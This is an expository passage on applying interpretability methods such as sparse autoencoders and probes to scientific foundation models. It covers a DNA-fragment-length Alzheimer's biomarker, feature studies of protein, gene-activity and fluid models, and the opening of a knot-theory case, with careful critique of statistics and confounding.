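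## A blood test for Alzheimer's disease and the signal its model used

A language model can usually describe what predicts clicks on a headline, because people write headlines for other people. Describing what predicts a disease from DNA is harder. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026 with the company Prima Mente, reports an attempt to do this for Pleiades, Prima Mente's 7-billion-parameter model of DNA and its chemical marks, which can detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. The researchers traced the model's predictions mainly to the lengths of the DNA fragments in the blood, then built a small, readable classifier to test whether length alone could detect the disease.

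### DNA fragments in the blood

Cells release DNA into the blood when they die, and some also release it actively (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023, *Cell-Free DNA Fragmentomics*). This cell-free DNA consists of short fragments, and one blood sample contains millions of them from many tissues.

Some fragments carry methyl groups, small chemical tags that cells attach to the DNA letter C. The tags help control which genes are active without changing the DNA sequence. Different kinds of cell have different patterns of tags, so a fragment's methylation gives a clue to where it came from.

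A fragment's length depends partly on how the cell packed its DNA. DNA winds around clusters of protein like thread around a row of spools, with about 147 base pairs (pairs of DNA letters) on each spool and a short link to the next. Enzymes cut the exposed links more easily than the wound DNA. The most common fragment length in blood is therefore about 167 base pairs, or one spool plus about 20 base pairs of link, according to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*. Fragments from tumours are generally shorter, so cancer researchers were already studying fragment length. Goodfire says nobody had systematically tried using it for Alzheimer's.

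### How Pleiades detects the disease

Prima Mente trained Pleiades much as developers train a language model, on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token is either a DNA letter or a marker for a methyl group, and the model learned to predict the next token. Prima Mente then trained it further to reconstruct its input. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes the training data as proprietary, so outside researchers can't easily repeat this training.

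To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente used more than 30 billion DNA fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of the disease. Patients and healthy controls were similar in age and sex. The researchers kept only fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to Alzheimer's. Pleiades turns each fragment into an embedding. A second network combines the embeddings from each region into one, then combines those into one embedding per person, which it uses to predict whether the person has the disease.

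Its AUROC was about 0.82, according to the newsletter Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146*. But Prima Mente's scientists could not tell from the prediction which of thousands of possible signals to investigate in the laboratory.

### Which signals the model used

The researchers first used probes on Pleiades's last layer to test what a simple model could predict from the embedding of a single fragment. The probes predicted the fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its location in the genome less accurately. The disease classifier could still use location because it grouped the fragments by region.

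Pleiades unsurprisingly represents length, since a model that processes a sequence letter by letter can easily track its position. The probes also could not show whether the disease classifier relied on length, methylation or something else.

To find out, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, which gave them a list of separate features. They used gradient attribution to estimate how much the classifier's output would change if a feature became slightly more or less active. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Goodfire's team had expected methylation to be the main signal, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

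The nine features responded to length in different ways, so the researchers examined how Pleiades represents length. When they reduced the embeddings to three dimensions, fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve. They measured how sharply the curve bends at each point because they thought the model might represent some lengths more precisely than others. Two of the lengths that stood out were 147 and 167 base pairs, which match the spool and the spool plus its link. However, Goodfire describes 167 base pairs inconsistently, in one place as the point where the curve bends least and in another as a peak. The model may also have learned these lengths well just because they are very common in blood, whether or not they matter to the disease.

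### From 2,478 candidates to 11

If Pleiades detects Alzheimer's from fragment length, a much simpler model given only lengths should be able to detect it too. The researchers chose seven measures of length, including the mean, the median and the share of fragments shorter than a spool. They calculated each measure in 354 regions of the genome, chosen for four types of cell, which gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate features.

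They then replaced each value with its rank among the same person's regions. Suppose three regions have average fragment lengths of 170, 166 and 161 base pairs. If one laboratory's method makes every fragment look five base pairs shorter, the values become 165, 161 and 156, but the ranks stay the same. Ranking therefore removes differences between laboratories that affect all regions equally, but not those that affect some regions more than others.

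With 2,478 candidate features and only 81 people, chance can easily make a feature look useful. At the usual 5% significance level, about 124 features would appear to be related to Alzheimer's even if none were. The researchers used bootstrapping to choose among them. They drew 81 people at random from the original 81, allowing repeats, and selected the most useful features. After doing this 100 times, they kept the 11 features selected at least 90 times and used them in a logistic regression.

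Bootstrapping removes features that look useful because of a few unusual people. But each draw contains, on average, about 51 of the same 81 people, so most draws will also contain any chance pattern that runs through the whole group, as well as any difference in how the study collected blood from patients and controls. Detecting these problems requires data from new people.

Goodfire calls the small classifier a distillation of Pleiades. Distillation usually means training a small model to copy a large one's predictions. The researchers instead took the idea that length matters and some of the cut-offs from Pleiades, then looked for the length measures that best separated patients from controls. Even if the two models had the same score, they could be right about different patients. The small classifier is therefore a better test of whether length predicts Alzheimer's than of whether Pleiades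 works the same way.

### What a test on 25 people can show

The researchers tested the classifier on 25 people from another study, OPTIMA (the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing). They also used the same selection procedure to build classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the DNA came from. The intervals in the table show the uncertainty from testing so few people.

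| Information used | AUROC on OPTIMA | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell-type estimates | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length is entirely above 0.5, so length probably does better than guessing in people like these. But the interval is wide, and includes performance from barely useful to excellent. The other two kinds of information may be useless on their own or about as good as fragment length.

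The uncertainty is so large because there were only 25 people. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's and 13 did not, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 patient-control pairs, and an AUROC of 0.78 would mean that the classifier ranked about 122 of them correctly. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change 13 pairs and lower the AUROC by 0.08. That is more than the gain from 0.78 to 0.84 when the researchers added methylation and cell types, so this gain could easily be due to chance.

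The difference between length and methylation is larger, at 0.23, but the test doesn't establish it either. If the errors in the two scores were independent, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if both classifiers were equally good. The uncertainty may be smaller because both classifiers ranked the same 25 people. With 250 people and the same score, the interval for fragment length would shrink to roughly 0.72 to 0.84, narrow enough for most of these comparisons.

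The researchers tested the classifier on people whose data they had not used to build it. *The dangers of data double dipping* warns that blood tests for Alzheimer's can look more accurate than they are when researchers build and test them on the same data. Goodfire describes the classifier's performance as strong on the original 81 people and moderate on the new ones.

Methylation has given weak results before. *Plasma cell-free DNA methylation marks for episodic memory impairment*, a small study of Finnish twins, found no methylation marks in cell-free DNA that were significantly related to memory performance. It also found that the fragments covered little of the genome and varied greatly from person to person. Other groups have reported that methylation can detect Alzheimer's. Goodfire did not test their classifiers directly, because its comparison used its own summaries of methylation,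 such as the average in each region.

On its *Life Sciences* page, which advertises its services, Goodfire calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model and says the classifier outperformed earlier kinds of biomarker. The research article more cautiously describes the work as an early proof of concept and presents interpretability as a tool for "hypothesis triage", meaning deciding which ideas to test first. The evidence supports the article's description better. Fragment length was already a standard measurement in cancer research, so somebody could have tried it for Alzheimer's without Pleiades. The analysis gave the team a reason to try it before the alternatives.

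### Parkinson's disease and other comparisons

The researchers also applied their final classifier to data on Parkinson's disease, where its AUROC was 0.51 (interval 0.41 to 0.62). They take this as a sign that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's rather than common to all diseases that destroy brain cells. If so, it would be useful for telling such diseases apart.

However, a score near 0.5 has other possible explanations. For example, a classifier that relied on how the Oxford study handled its blood samples would also fail on samples from elsewhere. To show that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, researchers would need to test the classifier on people with Alzheimer's, people with Parkinson's and healthy controls from the same clinics. It would have to detect the Alzheimer's patients and give the Parkinson's patients scores similar to those of the controls.

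Other brain conditions might also affect the length of DNA fragments in the blood. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared fragment lengths in 48 people who had just had a stroke and 20 healthy people. If length changes after a stroke, a classifier trained only on Alzheimer's patients and healthy controls might mistake stroke patients for Alzheimer's patients. This matters because doctors need to know why a patient already has memory problems, and seldom need a test to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people.

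### Disease or blood tube

Goodfire acknowledges that attribution can show what a model uses, but not whether the signal comes from the disease or from the way researchers collected the data. The hospital models had this problem with side markers on X-rays, and a model in a blood study might have it with the type of tube that held the blood.

*Confounding by geography and anticoagulant compromises proposed ALS diagnostic model and biomarkers* (Kornilov, 2025) describes such a case. Chia and colleagues had reported that blood proteins could diagnose ALS, a disease of the nerve cells that control muscles, with 98% accuracy. But the Italian samples were in heparin tubes and the American ones were in EDTA tubes. Both substances stop blood from clotting, but they affect protein measurements differently. About 85% of the ALS patients' samples were in heparin tubes, while all 194 samples from people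 with other neurological diseases were in EDTA tubes. A model could therefore rule out ALS in many people by using the effect of EDTA on the measurements.

Kornilov checked for this by training a model to predict the tube from the proteins, and its AUROC was 0.999. A model for ALS scored 0.951 when both countries' samples were in the training and test sets, but 0.774 when Kornilov trained it on one country and tested it on the other. The tubes may not explain the whole drop, because the Italian data included no other neurological diseases, so a model trained on that data had no examples of some of the groups it had to classify. NEFL, a protein already known as a sign of ALS, was still linked to the disease despite the problem with the tubes.

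Handling can also affect the DNA in a blood sample. If a tube stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and add their own DNA, much of it in long pieces. Suppose the controls in a study gave blood at a research centre and the patients at a clinic across town. The patients' samples might wait longer, and fragment length would then predict the diagnosis because of the delay rather than the disease.

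The OPTIMA result is some evidence against this explanation. Goodfire says that OPTIMA differed from the original study in the participants' ages, the method of diagnosis and possibly the collection and sequencing of samples, so an artefact specific to the first study should not have helped the model in OPTIMA. But both studies come from Oxford, and if researchers in both handled patients' samples differently from controls' in the same way, the same artefact could appear in both.

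### Why Alzheimer's might change fragment length

Biologists have several possible explanations for a real difference. Hu, Ding and Jiang (2022) explain in *Emerging frontiers of cell-free DNA fragmentomics* that cell-free DNA breaks in patterns that depend on the tissue it came from. *Cell-free placental DNA* reports that during pregnancy the most common fragment length is 143 base pairs for DNA from the placenta and 166 for the mother's own. So if more brain or immune cells die in Alzheimer's, the mixture of lengths in the blood could change.

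But the change might be very small. If brain cells supplied an extra 1% of the fragments, and these were 23 base pairs shorter than the rest, the average length would fall by 0.23 base pairs. A change in the mixture should also show up in the cell-type estimates, but these did little better than guessing. This result is weak evidence against the idea, because it comes from only 25 people.

Alzheimer's might instead change how cells pack their DNA, leaving different stretches exposed to enzymes. Goodfire's team favours an explanation of this kind. Many of the 11 selected features measured the share of fragments shorter than the DNA wound around one spool, which the researchers see as support for the hypothesis that disturbed packing produces truncated fragments. Some of the regions also lie within 10,000 base pairs of genes that are known or plausible risk factors for Alzheimer's. But there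 are so many genes that researchers could probably find a plausible one near many regions, and nobody has shown that these regions control the genes near them.

Another possibility is that the disease changes the activity of the enzymes that cut DNA in the blood. On its own, this should shorten fragments from every region by a similar amount, and ranking the regions would hide this change. The classifier must be using differences between regions, so altered enzymes would explain its success only if they affected some regions more than others.

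Fragment length is not a cause of Alzheimer's in any of these accounts. Even if the disease changes how DNA is packed, the fragments are probably a by-product, and lengthening them would not help patients. The change could also come from something that often accompanies the disease, such as a medicine or weight loss. A test can work by detecting a by-product, but a company looking for a drug target needs to know what produces it. Goodfire's study ends with a testable claim about which fragment lengths predict the disease, but why they do is still unexplained.

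### Studies that would separate the explanations

A few fairly simple studies would remove much of the doubt.

- Draw two tubes of blood from the same person, process one immediately and leave the other for a day. If the 11 features change as much between the tubes as they do between patients and controls, handling could explain the result.
- Use Kornilov's check on healthy people only, and try to predict the clinic, the type of tube or the sequencing batch from the 11 features. If this works, researchers should find out whether patients and controls differed in the same respects.
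- Fix the classifier's 11 features and weights, then collect blood in the same way from several hundred people with memory problems before anyone knows their diagnosis. Report the result for each clinic separately.
- Use methylation to sort the fragments by cell type. If dying brain cells are responsible, the extra short fragments should carry the marks of brain cells.
- Compare how DNA is packed at the selected regions in brain and immune cells from people with and without Alzheimer's. If the packing is the same, the favoured explanation is probably wrong.
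- Take blood from the same people over several years. A change that appears before symptoms and before any treatment cannot be an effect of the medicines.

Some of this work may be under way. Goodfire said in January 2026 that validation in larger groups had begun, and in *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* it promises to publish experiments to validate the biomarkers. The trade magazine GEN reported in February that Prima Mente was running long-term studies with both blood samples and brain tissue, which could help test the explanations based on packing. No independent replication appears to have come out by early December 2026.

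Prima Mente is also sponsoring SANDBOX, a British study of faster dementia diagnosis. The study is enrolling 1,000 patients and uses blood kits that keep samples stable at room temperature, according to MediWales' *Groundbreaking research study into earlier diagnosis of dementia opens in Wales* (2025). NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* listed the Edinburgh site as still in setup, with a start date of September 2026, and limited participation to people who are on a memory clinic waiting list and have no dementia diagnosis. Collecting blood before diagnosis makes it much less likely that staff will treat samples differently if they come from people who are later diagnosed.

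But SANDBOX may not answer the question about fragment length. The Health Research Authority's summary, *Project SANDBOX*, lists epigenetic markers (chemical marks such as methylation) and the protein p-tau217 among the study's blood tests, but does not mention fragment length. The study is not independent of Prima Mente either, since its chief investigator also works there.

Any test based on fragment length will also have to compete with protein tests. Thompson (2026) reports in *FDA approves first Alzheimer's blood test for Americans as young as 40* that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a blood test in August 2026 for people aged 40 and over with possible symptoms of Alzheimer's. The test measures amyloid and tau, proteins that build up in the brains of people with the disease. GEN gives Pleiades a success rate of 89% for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, and 97% when combined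 with protein markers such as p-tau217. Without the success rate for the proteins alone, readers can't tell how much the DNA added.

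## What has been found inside models of proteins, cells and fluids

The Alzheimer's researchers looked inside a DNA model to explain a single prediction. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders to list every feature they can find in a scientific foundation model, hoping that some will be new to science. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes this aim as studying the model to study the biology. This approach is easiest to judge in fields where scientists have something to check the features against. Biologists have catalogues of the working parts of proteins and experiments that reduce the activity of one gene at a time, and physicists know the equations that govern fluids.

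### Matching protein features to a catalogue

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Protein language models treat this chain as text. During training, a program hides some of the amino acids and the model learns to predict them from the rest. The training data doesn't include what each protein does, yet biologists can use the model's internal activity to predict a protein's structure and function.

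Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, studied the smallest version of ESM-2, a widely used model of this kind. Each of its six layers describes every amino acid by 320 numbers, which Simon and Zou turned into 10,240 features using sparse autoencoders. They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which curators label the known parts of proteins. The concepts include binding sites, where a protein attaches to another molecule, and domains, sections that fold into a characteristic shape.

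They scored each match by

$$F_1 = 2 \times \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision here is the share of a feature's activating amino acids that carry the label. Recall would normally be the share of labelled amino acids that activate the feature, but Simon and Zou used the share of labelled domains in which at least one amino acid activates it. The choice matters for a feature that responds to only two positions in a domain hundreds of amino acids long. It found those positions in all 45 test proteins with no false alarms, so its precision is 1, but its ordinary recall is only 0.011 and its F1 is about 0.02. Counting domains instead raises both recall and F1 to 1. This is reasonable for a feature that marks specific positions, but it means that even a perfect score doesn't show that a feature responds to the whole domain.

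A feature counted as a match if its F1 was above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. Up to 2,548 features in a layer passed, covering up to 143 concepts. Among the model's own neurons, at most 46 in a layer passed, covering 15 concepts. The gap is smaller in proportional terms, since 2,548 is 25% of the features in a layer and 46 is 14% of the neurons. The comparison also used only high values, so it would have missed a concept that a neuron marks with strongly negative activity, which Cammarata counts as a separate case.

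Still, having many candidate features does not guarantee matches. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's parameters and repeated the work, no feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds responded to particular amino acids. *RumiFold* (2026), a study of a language model that folds proteins, instead used an untrained autoencoder as a control. In the trained autoencoder, 13.7% of features matched a label, compared with 1.1% in the untrained one. Korznikov and colleagues found much smaller differences between trained and partly random autoencoders for ordinary language models, though they used different tests.

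Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, used the language model Claude to compare the features with the known properties of each protein and describe in plain English what each feature detects. The features most often represented a protein's family or certain functions, such as metabolic processes, according to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*.

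A good match between a feature and a known pattern can still be misleading. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) trained an autoencoder that encourages nearby amino acids to activate the same features. They tested it on 270 motifs, short patterns with a known function. The best feature for each motif distinguished amino acids inside the motif from those outside it with a median AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary autoencoder. But one feature matched 17 different motifs, all at the same end of the protein chain. It was active in 96% of proteins with a known motif at that end and in 39% of randomly chosen proteins. A researcher who had checked only one of the 17 motifs could easily have named the feature after it.

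### Were any of the protein features new?

Simon and Zou looked for new information among the features' apparent mistakes. One feature responds to a single position in a motif called the Nudix box. It was highly active in one protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, does list the motif for that protein, so the feature had correctly detected a motif that was missing from Swiss-Prot's labels. They found a second missing label in the same way, for a domain in a family of enzymes.

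These labels were new to Swiss-Prot but already known elsewhere. Reviewers of *InterPLM* said that simpler tools such as BLAST, which searches for proteins with similar sequences, could probably have supplied them. In a third case, Simon and Zou went beyond the databases and proposed where a group of bacterial enzymes binds a sugar compound and magnesium. They inferred the positions from one enzyme with labelled sites and say the proposals still need validation.

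Most features had no Swiss-Prot label. Simon and Zou had Claude describe 1,200 features and then use the descriptions to predict how strongly other proteins would activate them. The median correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.72. However, Claude also saw database information about the new proteins, so it could often have succeeded by recognising a protein's family. One described feature responds to a kind of spiral that biologists have already named but Swiss-Prot doesn't label.

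The researchers also showed that ESM-2 uses some of its features. In collagen, the amino acid glycine appears at every third position. When they increased the activation of three features for this pattern at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three positions along. This is good evidence about how the model works, but biochemists already knew that collagen repeats this way.

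Gujral told MIT News that people might learn new biology by looking inside such models "at some point when the models get a lot more powerful". James Fraser, a biophysicist not involved in that study, is less confident. He told Lius, in *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*, that using AI to interpret AI leads down a rabbit hole, and that it is very hard to work out directly what the features represent.

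### 107,000 features of gene activity

Genes control one another partly through transcription factors, which are proteins that turn other genes up or down. Researchers can ask whether a model of cells has learned which factor controls which genes, a harder question than whether a feature has a familiar name. A model that had learned this would be much more useful for choosing drug targets than one that had learned only which genes tend to be active together, or co-expressed.

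In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied two models of gene activity. Geneformer learned from about 30 million cells, each written as a list of genes ranked by activity, and scGPT learned from about 33 million cells to predict the activity of hidden genes. Kendiukhov trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of both models and obtained 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT.

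Kendiukhov labeled features by checking whether the 20 genes that most activate each one overlap with gene sets in five databases more than chance would explain. The databases list pathways (genes that work together on one task), proteins that interact, and known targets of transcription factors. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's received at least one label. One feature in Geneformer's first layer responds to genes involved in cell division.

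Kendiukhov then removed 50 labelled features from a late layer of Geneformer, one at a time, to see which predictions changed. For the median feature, predictions for genes that fit its label changed 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. The same test on scGPT gave a ratio of 0.98, or almost no difference, but the result is hard to interpret because Kendiukhov had to give the model a placeholder value instead of each gene's real activity.

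Geneformer therefore contains, and to some extent uses, a good deal of organised biological information. But genes in the same pathway tend to be active in the same cells, so a model could learn all of this from co-expression.

### Why two genes can rise together

Suppose biologists measure genes A and B in 100 cells. Both are active in 45 cells, neither is active in 45, only A is active in 5, and only B in 5. The genes' activity is clearly correlated, and there are at least three possible reasons. A may switch on B, B may switch on A, or a third gene may switch on both.

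All three can produce exactly these counts, so measuring a million more undisturbed cells would not distinguish them, but switching genes off would. B is active in 50 of the 100 cells. Among the 50 cells without active A, it is active in 5, or 10%. If A controls B and the biologists switch A off everywhere, B should stay active in only about 10 of the 100 cells. If A has no influence on B, B's activity should not change.

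| What controls what | Cells with B active after switching off A | Cells with A active after switching off B |
|---|---|---|
| A switches on B | 10 | 50 |
| B switches on A | 50 | 10 |
| A third gene switches on both | 50 | 50 |

Geneformer and scGPT learned from measurements of cells, without experiments of this kind to show which gene acts on which. They could do well at their task by using correlations between genes, just as the cow classifier could do well by using whatever tends to appear with a cow.

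### The test on 48 transcription factors

Kendiukhov tested for regulation in four steps, using published data from CRISPRi, a method that reduces the activity of a chosen gene in living cells. The data came from a single human leukaemia cell line.

1. Take 20 cells in which experimenters had turned down a particular transcription factor, and run them through Geneformer.
2. Find the features whose activity differs clearly from that in undisturbed cells.
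3. List the genes that activate those features most.
4. Check whether that list contains more of the factor's known targets than chance would explain.

Turning down a gene changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes tested, 48 of which were transcription factors. But the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 factors, or 6.2%. Kendiukhov had set 30% as the standard for success.

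The problem might have been that the autoencoder was trained only on leukaemia cells. Kendiukhov therefore trained new ones on a mixture that also included immune, kidney and lung cells. At the four layers tested, 0, 4, 5 and 1 of the 48 factors passed. The best result, 5 of 48, is the 10.4% that the study reports. None of these five factors had been among the first three, which suggests that some of the passes were due to chance.

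Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer itself is the bottleneck. The result is consistent with a model that has learned co-expression and little regulation, but the test could also miss regulation that the model has learned. On average, fewer than three features responded to each gene, so step 3 produced a list of about 50 genes at most. The database of known targets is also far from complete, as Kendiukhov acknowledges. Applying step 4 to the raw measurements from the same cells would be a useful check. If the known targets don't stand out there either, their absence from the features is little evidence about what Geneformer has learned.

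Passing the test would not have proved much about causes either. Geneformer received the cells after the experimenters had disturbed them, so its input already contained the effects. A stricter test would give the model an undisturbed cell and have it predict the effect of switching off a gene.

In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared several deep learning models, including scGPT, on predictions of this kind. For genes whose effects the models had not seen in training, none consistently did better than very simple baselines. One baseline made the same prediction for every gene, the average change across the training experiments. This is stronger evidence that the models of the time had learned little usable information about gene regulation, because it doesn't depend on autoencoders or lists of known targets.

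An earlier study by Kendiukhov reached a similar conclusion from the models' attention scores, which measure how much a transformer draws on one gene when it processes another. Simple facts about individual genes predicted regulation better than the scores did. Kendiukhov suggests that the models' original training include predicting the results of such experiments. This is a more modest change than Posner and colleagues' proposal to build in mechanisms.

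### Whorls in a simulated fluid

Fluids are better understood, because the Navier–Stokes equations describe their motion. *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics* (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026) examines Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter foundation model trained on simulations of 19 kinds of physical system, from stars to sound waves. The paper focuses on one of the simplest, a shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and curl into swirls where they meet. Walrus's training data included these shear-flow simulations.

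The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer and got 22,528 features, far too many to inspect by eye. They ranked them by how closely each feature's total activity followed the flow's enstrophy,

$$\mathcal{E} = \int |\omega|^2 \, dx$$

where ω is the vorticity, a measure of how fast the fluid is spinning at each point. Enstrophy is therefore a measure of the total spin, and it changes as whorls form and fade. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with it over the course of one simulation.

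But between 6 and 10% of the features, well over a thousand, also passed the threshold of 0.30, which the researchers set by shuffling the enstrophy values in time and measuring how strong the correlations could be by chance. That threshold is probably too low. Enstrophy changes smoothly, so any feature that steadily rises or falls during the simulation will correlate with it, even if the feature has nothing to do with spin. Shuffling removes the smoothness, so the test underestimates how often such coincidences occur.

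The researchers then mapped where the top features were active in three simulations with different settings. Early on, at step 15, the maps for two of the simulations were very similar. One feature was active in the columns of fluid shown in blue in the researchers' pictures, and another in the yellow columns. By step 40 the similarity had mostly disappeared. Whorls of similar shape did not reliably activate the same features, and a feature could change its behaviour completely from one step to the next. In the third simulation, even the top features showed no clear pattern.

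Rosenfeld and Sonnewald consider several reasons for this.

- Walrus may blur the flow, leaving less structure to represent. Its predictions for a single step look perfect to the eye, but they contain too little energy at medium scales and too much at small ones.
- Walrus may represent the structure by many weakly active features, so that no single feature shows it.
- The fault may lie in the method, since they examined one layer with one autoencoder.

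The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the set-up. Walrus received six true frames from the simulation for every prediction, so its errors could not build up over time. Blurring could still happen inside the network, but it would have to affect late frames more than early ones. The researchers also ranked features by only one physical quantity, so a feature that tracked another quantity, such as pressure, might never have reached the top of the list.

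The study is a single case, and it doesn't show that Walrus lacks the physics. The orbit experiments are a reason for caution, since force was harder to read from the network that predicted better. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald leave open whether Walrus has learned something physicists don't recognise or found an effective shortcut.

### Why a catalogue favours rediscovery

In the protein and cell studies, a feature counts as a success when it matches something people have already labelled. Suppose an autoencoder produces 100 features, of which 20 match existing labels, 5 detect real patterns that nobody knows about, and 75 are noise. Its score is 20%. A better autoencoder with the same 20 matches and ten unknown patterns instead of five would also score 20%.

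The problem also affects which features researchers see. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders for each layer and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot annotations. This is a sensible way to avoid a bad autoencoder, but it favors autoencoders that rediscover what biologists have already annotated.

The share of features with labels is a crude measure even of known biology. *RumiFold* also examined the features of the protein model that supplies its input. Of these, 21.3% had labels, compared with 13.6% of RumiFold's own features before it was trained on protein function, but most were detectors for protein families. They covered only 17 of 141 kinds of binding site, while RumiFold's own features covered 32.

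Any discovery would have to be among the unlabelled features, and it is hard to tell which of them deserve attention. In Geneformer, at least 95% of unlabelled features belonged to groups that also contained labelled ones. This may be only weak evidence that they are biologically meaningful, because each layer had just 6 to 12 such groups, which covered nearly all its features. Kendiukhov accepts that sharing a group may therefore be almost unavoidable.

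*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 wrote detailed biological descriptions for all 16,384 features of one protein model. These descriptions are a useful starting point, but some will be of features that are noise, because GPT-5 described every feature.

### Labels that make predictions

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to turn such descriptions into falsifiable claims. Boltz-1 is an open-source model that, like AlphaFold, predicts protein structures. They first tested whether each feature responds to anything consistent. A language model saw four stretches of protein that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and had to pick the odd one out. A feature passed if the language model was right in at least half of the trials, compared with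 a fifth by guessing. Of 141 features, 17 passed.

This test was easier than it looked. A simple rule that only compared the highlighted amino acids did slightly better overall than the language model, and it passed the test on 16 of the same 17 features. The language model was apparently using little more than each feature's preference for particular amino acids, such as histidine.

The researchers then had a language model describe each feature in one sentence, and worked out by hand what each description implied. For example, if a feature "fires on zinc-coordination residues", it should be active unusually often at the amino acids that hold a zinc atom in place.

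Whether a feature picks out zinc sites "unusually often" depends on the comparison. Suppose a collection has 10,000 amino acids, of which 400 are cysteines or histidines, and 40 of those 400 hold zinc. A feature that picks cysteines and histidines at random, regardless of zinc, will hit zinc sites 10% of the time. That is 25 times the rate among all amino acids (0.4%), but no higher than the rate among cysteines and histidines. Jedryszek and Crook used the second, stricter comparison.

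The descriptions named the right amino acids for all 17 features. Their claims about context, such as zinc binding, held in 11 of the 16 cases that the researchers could test. The other five failed, though their descriptions would have looked convincing. One feature whose description held up responded to 9 of the 23 copies of a three-letter motif in the data and, in proteins with that motif, to no other histidine.

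Biologists already knew these motifs well. The researchers could check the predictions only against existing labels, so this method can reject a wrong description of known biology but can't confirm a new one. Jedryszek and Crook say claims beyond those labels might need laboratory experiments. They also say their tests don't show whether Boltz-1 uses the features.

They also found that a common safeguard can discard the interesting features. Researchers often trust a feature more if it reappears when they retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. In Boltz-1, this filter kept most features that simply track one amino acid, but removed the motif detector and all the zinc detectors.

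Other researchers have tested feature labels on new data. Evo 2, a model of DNA, has a feature that its developers linked to prophages, viruses that have inserted themselves into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, reports that the feature marks them cleanly in some genomes but gives a noisy signal in others. The label is partly right, but a researcher who had seen only the clean examples would have trusted it too much.

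Laboratory measurements can test features without relying on a catalogue. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* examined mutations that reduce the activity of labelled features, such as one for a binding site. Proteins had lost more function in experiments when the mutation silenced a feature at more positions. Hou and colleagues used measurements of how stably 412 protein domains fold to select 1,404 relevant features from their autoencoder. On domains left out of the selection, the median correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for ESM-2 across all the domains. Some gain was likely, since ESM-2 had not been fitted to stability data. Hou and colleagues also used the features to design more stable domains, but evaluated those designs only by computer.

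## Knot theory: from a network's prediction to a proved theorem

Biologists have little to check an unlabelled feature in a protein model against, but mathematicians who find an unfamiliar pattern can try to prove it. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team from DeepMind, Oxford and Sydney did this for knots. They trained a network to predict one property of a knot from several others, worked out which inputs mattered, and proved a theorem. Duede used this example to argue that opacity does no harm in discovery.

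### The signature and the space around a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Two knots are equivalent if someone could move one into the shape of the other without cutting it. An invariant is a quantity that is the same for all equivalent knots, so two knots with different values cannot be equivalent.

The signature, written σ, is an invariant from algebra. To compute it, a mathematician takes a surface that has the knot as its edge, draws loops on it, and records how the loops wind around one another in a square table of numbers (a matrix). The signature is the number of the matrix's positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. Eigenvalues are the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions. For the trefoil, the simplest knot, the matrix can have −2 in the top-left and bottom-right corners and 1 in the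 other two. Its eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so the signature is −2. The trefoil's mirror image has a signature of 2, so nobody can deform one into the other.

Other invariants come from geometry. Most knots are hyperbolic, which means the space around them can have a curved geometry in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Each hyperbolic knot K allows only one such geometry, so distances and volumes in it are invariants too. One is vol(K), the finite total volume of the space around the knot.

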